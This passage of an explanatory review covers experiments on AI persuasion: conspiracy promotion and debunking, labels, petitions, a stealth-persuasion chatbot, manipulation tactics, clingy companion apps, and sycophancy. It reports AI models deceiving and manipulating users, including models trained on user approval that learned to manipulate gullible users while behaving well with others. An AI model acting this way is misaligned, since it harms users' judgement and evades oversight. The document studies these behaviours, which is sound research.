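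To study claim density, the team also compared results across the randomly assigned instructions rather than across individual conversations. A curious participant who asks a lot of questions will draw more claims out of the model and may also be easier to persuade, so comparing individual conversations would be misleading.

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each instruction. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.76, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation is imprecise (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99) because there were only eight instructions.

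This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation, but it doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the claims. A model told to use evidence may also write at greater length or sound more authoritative, and either could persuade people. Across the three experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. The 2026 contests gave similar evidence, since slowing and shortening the AI's replies reduced both its claims and its persuasive effect. The finding may apply only to opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the instruction to use information had a larger effect than other instructions on attitudes, but not on behaviour.

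### Personal targeting adds little

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a model's arguments to each person, which many people worry about, increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tried putting the participant's starting opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included such details, and giving personal data to the reward model. The data included age, gender, education, ideology and party. None of the three methods added more than 1 point.

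The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. A campaign would gain about five times as much from telling its chatbot to use facts as from giving it personal data.

Smaller studies have had mixed results on personalisation. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters only when it had personal details about the opponent. But it could write only a sentence or two at a time, and choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for just one. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews studies in which messages matched to personality or values beat generic ones, and large studies in which personalisation had little benefit over a good generic instruction. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic appeals in one experiment but not in the other. In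 both, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a campaign with poor data could do better with a generic appeal.

The figure of 0.43 points measures only how much more persuasive a model becomes when it knows a few facts about a person beforehand. Even the models without personal data could adapt to the person, because every participant typed replies that the model could respond to. The experiment didn't test a model that had read months of someone's private conversations, which a chatbot company may have on record.

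### More persuasive, less accurate

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored each from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. 81% of claims scored above 50, the team's threshold for accuracy.

Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model made free models slightly less accurate, and the newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. In the 500 conversations the researchers identified as likely to be most persuasive, the models moved opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims each,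 of which 30% were inaccurate.

The false claims could have caused the extra persuasion or just been a side effect of making so many claims. To find out, the team told one model to make information up. It became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict extra persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion. The evidence favours a side effect, since false claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones, but no better.

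In that case a model that knew more could be both persuasive and accurate, and one newer model was. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same instruction to use information and tested it on 60 of the same issues. It made 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the 2025 experiments, and the same checking procedure rated 95.7% of them accurate. Opinions moved by 12.6 points. The older average covers all eight instructions, so the rise in claims is partly due to the instruction, but the accuracy is far higher than in any earlier result for that instruction.

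### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test than policy opinions of whether truth itself helps a persuader, because policy opinions are rarely true or false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the model's arguments true.

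The effects in the study's two experiments, 0.79 and 1.15 SD, are very large for psychology. This is partly because the study included only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, which narrowed the spread of answers and made the standard deviation small. In a 2026 replication, belief fell about 13 points more than in an active control group, or 0.88 SD. In a sample with a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is usual for political opinions, the same shift would be roughly 0.5 SD.

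*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations work by removing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first experiment, the ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The effect was about as large when the model said it was only informing people, when the researchers called the exchange a debate, and when the replies were half as long. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

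The result for shorter replies is some evidence against the idea that each extra claim adds persuasion. Those replies contained 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. If each claim added 0.30 points, the effect should have been about 2.6 points smaller. Instead it was 2.7 points larger, and the interval (from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger) excludes a drop that large. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted claims differently and studied different beliefs, but it suggests that a few claims that answer a person's own reasons can persuade as much as a long list.

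The effect is smaller in harder cases. Among people who said their theory was very important to how they saw the world, belief fell by 8.0 points, or 0.45 SD. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested a model on theories about the shootings of Donald Trump in July 2024 and Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Few facts were available, and the model lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant chat (0.38 and 0.37 SD). After the Trump shooting, it relied less on evidence and more on urging caution while so little was known, but it still did better than a fact sheet.

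### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A computer then assigned the model to argue for or against it. The model had permission to lie, except in the experiment that required it to be truthful.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
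|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

On average, the models were about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, because it complied with 97% of requests to argue for the theory. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against one.

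Truth helped in some ways. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a theory made them much less willing to share posts that supported it, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would share. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

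Requiring accuracy cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory when it had to stick to facts. But a model can still lead people to a false conclusion using only true statements, by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. In the two experiments without the accuracy rule, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. Among the newer models, Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini (41% compared with 82% and 89%) and raised belief at least as much.

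When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, though the other three companies' models did not resist it.

The two sets of experiments suggest that people respond to what looks like relevant evidence and have little means of checking it during a conversation. A chatbot can lead them towards the truth or away from it, depending on its instructions and on what its developer has trained it to refuse. However, the models raised belief only in people who were already unsure, so nobody knows whether they could convince a firm sceptic. The correction also came minutes after the false claims, and someone misled outside an experiment may never get one. And because every model was told to take a side, the results don't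 show what a chatbot does when a user brings up a conspiracy theory and it has no instructions on how to respond.

### Warnings and labels

People who can't judge the claims might still judge their source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the view most academic economists hold. Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

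Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller effect. The share of people who abandoned the misconception was 34% without the warning and 22% with it. The warning reduced persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans. People who saw it wrote more and argued back more, so they had not just stopped listening. The study had no group without a persuasive chat, so some of the 1.20-point drop might have happened without persuasion, in which case the warning removed more than 28% of the real effect.

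ChatGPT was correcting mistakes here, and a politician who warns people that it is biased could protect a false belief just as easily as a true one.

Telling people only that a text comes from an AI has much less effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies. They told some that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews studies in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but those ratings may not show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

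The same holds in conversation. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that talking with an AI reduces these beliefs even when people think it is a human. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a drop of about 12 points, whether the AI was described to participants as an AI or a human.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label on 1,500 UK adults in the week before the rule took effect. Opinions moved by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. The label gave people little new information, since 98% of those who didn't see one already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

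A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its aim of persuading them. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. In one of the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. That experiment was too small to rule out a large reduction, and its participants weren't told of any order to conceal the aim. People may object more to the concealment than to the persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that a disclosure like theirs depends on the campaign reporting its instructions honestly, and that its effect may fade with repeated exposure.

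## Experiments on real actions and in everyday chatbot use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to have a conversation and surveyed their opinions minutes later. In ordinary life, people may change an opinion without acting on it, or may never have such a conversation.

### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, from September 2025 and March 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or voting reform, without revealing its aim. An active control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

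Everyone could then sign the petition. To sign, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used newer models, different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect could have several causes.

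The model changed opinions less than behaviour. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD, while the 19.7-point rise in signing was an effect of at least 0.39 SD, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 points. The model changed opinions mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, but it raised signing mostly among those who did. Someone who already wants a ban on facial recognition can't be persuaded much further, but may never have signed a petition for one.

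The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions more did not reliably get more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

These correlations are weak evidence because they compare only eight strategies. With so few, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to explain. Better evidence is that, in both experiments, versions from which participants said they learned more also changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not get more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

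A model that could choose freely among the strategies did best, raising the signing rate by 23.7 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through small commitments towards a pledge added 20.6. Giving facts about the issue came last at 16.2, although it was among the best ways to change opinions. The other four strategies fell in between: emotional appeals, telling people they are the kind who act on their values, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what one person's action achieves.

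The gap between best and worst was only 7.5 points, so having the conversation mattered far more than which strategy the model used.

Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. The first experiment also included a more tedious task, in which participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. The persuasive chat added 2.3 clicks, but the effect was no longer detectable when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Models can also persuade people to give small sums. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did. Nobody has yet shown such effects on anything that takes much effort or money.

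### Voters and real candidates

Opinions about a presidential candidate are harder to change than opinions about an unfamiliar policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations lasted about six minutes, and the researchers instructed the model to be respectful and stick to facts.

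Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that chatting with a model that supported a candidate moved people by around 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chats mostly affected people who opposed the model's candidate, moving them by about 2 to 4 points. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, an effect of about 4 points is roughly four times the average for political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

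The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a chatbot there moved opponents of the candidate it supported by about 10 points. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had double-digit effects. Since that experiment was also in the United States, the small effect on the presidential race probably reflects how settled people's views of Harris and Trump were, rather than anything about Americans.

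A shift of a few points on a scale seldom changes a vote. In News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, says that about one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported changing how they intended to vote. According to an expert reaction from the Science Media Centre, the participants were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and the team did not measure actual voting.

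### Getting people into the conversation

Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers deliver the message themselves. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that this leaves out half of what determines a message's impact on a population, namely how many people it reaches.

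Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot by buying advertisements for one on Meta's social networks. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. They then offered $1 to anyone who had a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote two or more messages. If each of those conversations moved support by 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the offer would be 0.04 points.

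The team relied partly on these advertisements to estimate that a chatbot costs less per persuaded voter than ordinary campaigning. The comparison is biased toward the chatbot, because the researchers assumed that a campaign video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 12 academics and campaign professionals they had asked about the video gave a median estimate of 14%. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, far less than the chatbot.

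CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns have since used chatbots to text with voters before the November midterm elections, sometimes to learn what voters cared about and sometimes to change their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters targeted.

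Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the midterms, since Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with an AI. The reply rate is more direct evidence, though it comes from a single campaign.

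Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise says that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. But a company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could deliberately make its chatbot promote a claim in a similar but subtler way.

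### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice conversations and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

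For the first four weeks, participants got used to an unmodified chatbot. Those who already used another AI could import their preferences and instructions from it. The researchers paid everyone to complete weekly tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Trust in the service rose over this period from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

On 4 August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

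- The stealth group (1,422 people) got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to every person.
- The control group (1,106 people) kept the unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group (632 people) also kept the unmodified chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a different chatbot that openly argued against their view.

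The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against the policy with people who had supported it and for it with people who had opposed it. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted.

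The openings were rarer than the researchers had expected. Participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and the stealth group had 92,308 conversations in all. Yet after five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had come across the subject at least once.

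In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The overt group then had its persuasive conversation, while the others chatted about autumn, and everyone answered the questions again. The researchers also treated one question, about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, as a mock ballot, counting support as a yes vote and every other answer as a no.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
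|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on the mock ballot | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth effect on opinion was barely distinguishable from zero, and its effect on the mock ballot could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys during that period showed no clear effect at any point and no sign that one was building.

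### Why the stealth chatbot did so little

The 40% of people who never met the subject must have pulled the average down. If the chatbot had no effect on them, the whole effect came from the other 60%, and it is simple to work out how large it was for each of them:

effect per exposed person = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 SD

This is still only about a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation. Lack of exposure can't explain the entire gap, because then only about 9% of the group would have encountered the subject (0.034 ÷ 0.36), and more than six times that many did.

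Velez and colleagues did a stricter version of the calculation, dividing by the share of people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, because a mention of basic income isn't always an argument. Being in the stealth group raised that share by 51 percentage points, which gives 0.068 SD per person, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. Even the top of that range is well below 0.36.

More exposure didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive either. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but opinions moved no further in the top third. Both averages are low, so the result is little evidence of what twenty such conversations would do.

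A more likely explanation is that each mention was brief. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in a typical overt conversation. People in the stealth group had an average of 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side, so they read roughly 65 such words over eight weeks, while asking about something else.

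An earlier test on the same service supports this explanation. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had secret instructions to argue to half the participants that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The biased version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. The chatbot's aim was hidden in this test too, but it concerned the topic participants were there to discuss. The topics of the two tests may differ in other ways, but hiding the aim doesn't seem to prevent persuasion by itself.

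Timing probably also accounts for some of the gap. People in the overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, while people in the stealth group might have last encountered the subject weeks earlier. Among those in the stealth group who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.099 SD, though they weren't randomly selected. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If it faded as fast as in the 2025 experiments on what makes models persuasive, it would drop to about 0.14 SD within a month, which is still larger than the stealth effect but no longer ten times larger.

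### How far the result carries

A company that wanted to influence its users could train its chatbot to persuade, steer it towards biased sources, or have it bring up the subject more often than this one did. But even with this more restrained chatbot, the stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them (0.12 and 0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Stronger attempts at persuasion would make the bias easier to spot, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that chatbots have more difficulty persuading people who expect them to be biased.

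In other respects the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few people had firm views on basic income, the researchers paid participants to keep chatting, and they added features to create chances to bring the topic up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion, so a company that wanted to influence views on abortion would rarely get a natural chance to mention it.

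The experiment covered a single issue, so it can't rule out an effect from a broader strategy. A chatbot that leaned slightly to one side on every political subject would have many more chances to influence users, though outside auditors would also have more chances to detect the lean. A small effect on many people can also matter, since a shift of one percentage point, if real, could decide a close election.

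The stealth chatbot also had to interrupt people who hadn't asked for its opinion. When users ask a chatbot about politics themselves, its answer may influence them more. Such conversations are uncommon so far. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of people who ask at least once before an election must be higher than these shares of conversations.

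People in delusional spirals differ from the stealth group in both respects. They raise the subject themselves, so the chatbot doesn't have to find a way to bring it up, and they may return to it for hours at a time, as the father who asked about pi did. The experiment included nobody like this, so we can't use its small effect to predict what happens when a user and a chatbot spend weeks on one idea.

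## Experiments on manipulation and flattery

The persuasion experiments measured how much people's opinions changed, regardless of the method used. A chatbot that frightened people would get the same score as one that gave them sound figures if both shifted opinions by the same amount. To study manipulation, researchers also have to look at how the model tried to change people's minds.

### Manipulative means and harmful results

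Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate two ways in which manipulation can harm someone. Trying to get round a person's judgement is itself a harm, even if the attempt fails. The second harm occurs only if the attempt works and the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interests. If a chatbot invents a deadline to rush a man into investing his savings and he ignores it, only the first kind of harm has occurred.

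The Google DeepMind team measured the model's tactics and its effects on participants separately. They counted how many of the model's replies used at least one of eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people or groups, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model did the counting, after the researchers had checked its ratings against human ratings. The researchers also recorded whether participants changed their beliefs and acted on them.

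The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the persuader. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third of them read cards with arguments slanted towards one option. The rest chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one option. In half of these conversations, Gemini also had instructions to use the manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive people or make up facts.

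Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | Extra effect of telling Gemini to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed beliefs more and got more people to agree to sign a petition | None detected |
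| Finance | Both versions changed beliefs more and got more people to stake bonus money | Strengthened existing beliefs more often |
| Health | Only the manipulative version won over more opponents; the other strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did | Won over more opponents |

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. In those, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The higher rate made no detectable difference to what people believed or did.

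One reason may be that some of the tactics put people off. Participants were less likely to end up taking Gemini's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned others or raised doubts about the participant's surroundings. The team did not correct for the number of comparisons, and these are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting, for example.

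The 8.8% of replies rated manipulative came from conversations in which nobody had asked for manipulation. A company that blocked every request to manipulate people would still have a model that did it in about one in eleven replies when given something to argue for. Part of that figure may depend on what the rating model classified as manipulation. For example, a warning that police facial recognition could lead to wrongful arrests appeals to fear, but it may also be a fair argument.

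Results varied by country as well as by subject. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on Americans may be a poor guide to how a model affects people elsewhere.

The Gemini experiments provide much less evidence about harmful results than about manipulative methods. Gemini argued for the safe fund with some people and for the risky one with others, and moving imaginary money into a safe fund is not obviously harmful. The quiz in which Claude argued for wrong answers came closer to measuring harm, because quiz takers who believed Claude lost money. The Gemini experiments also had no active control, only the cards. The health cards were presented as reviews by other users and seem to have been unusually convincing, which would make Gemini look weaker.

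### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI classify the risk

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules for recognising when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. In September 2025, the company added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" where the stakes are high. In March 2026, the company called the level exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

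OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of the gravest risks and later added manipulation to a different list. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each graded from low to critical. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

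Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion would not easily meet these criteria, since its effects are usually gradual and hard to trace to one cause.

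Harmful manipulation reappeared in May 2026 as one of four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for each of the other three categories, but has set none for manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. It still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, but announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the Preparedness Framework would change again.

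Both companies are thinking mainly of people who misuse a model to influence others, such as a government running a propaganda campaign. A chatbot that flatters its users or clings to them doesn't fit that description well.

### Chatbots that plead with users to stay

Akbulut and colleagues had to set up a manipulative chatbot themselves, but De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for manipulation in apps that people already use. Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they earn more when users stay longer.

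Some users say goodbye before they leave a conversation, which gives the chatbot a chance to persuade them to stay. In three collections of real conversations, the share that included a goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and users who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

To see how the apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user and hold 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four rounds of messages before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then read the replies to the goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative by their criteria, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

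We can't tell from the audit whether any company designed its chatbot to do this. On some of these apps users create the characters, and the researchers chose popular ones, so a character may cling because its author wanted it to. But the result for Flourish suggests that companies can avoid the behaviour.

Next, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, then said goodbye. A computer chose Jessie's reply at random. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

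| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Further time spent, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user by the arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that the user is going without giving an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
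| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |

De Freitas and colleagues put the largest increase in engagement at 14 times, and the ratio of the average message counts is nearly 16. These ratios are so large only because people who got an ordinary goodbye hardly ever wrote again. The extra time people stayed is easier to interpret. Those who were promised one more thing stayed about 80 seconds longer.

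Curiosity explained why users stayed after the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to send more messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the user said goodbye. In about three-quarters of them, the user said again that they wanted to leave, and 43% of the users were polite about it, with some reassuring Jessie as they left.

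A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the promise of one more thing worked as well after a five-minute chat as after fifteen minutes, so it didn't depend on much of a relationship. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined getting it from an app. The replies with the grabbed arm and "I exist solely for you" made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people chatting longest, did neither, even though people rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye.

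It is arguable whether that reply is manipulation. It was ordinary conversation if Jessie really had something to add, and a small deception if not. The harm in this experiment was a minute or two of someone's time. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to spend months with a chatbot that does this whenever they try to leave.

### Training a model to please its users

A model can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to get good ratings from simulated users. Some users were gullible and rewarded harmful replies that pleased them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

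This is worrying because a test on typical users would find nothing wrong. Filtering the training examples with another model helped in some cases, but in others it only made the manipulation more subtle. However, the users were language models, and the models being trained were small even for 2024. The experiment showed that training on approval can have this effect, but it did not show that any company's chatbot has learned to manipulate users.

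A few months later, OpenAI had trouble with user approval in a real product. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users were soon posting examples of it praising terrible ideas. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the fuller of its two posts on the episode, that as well as flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

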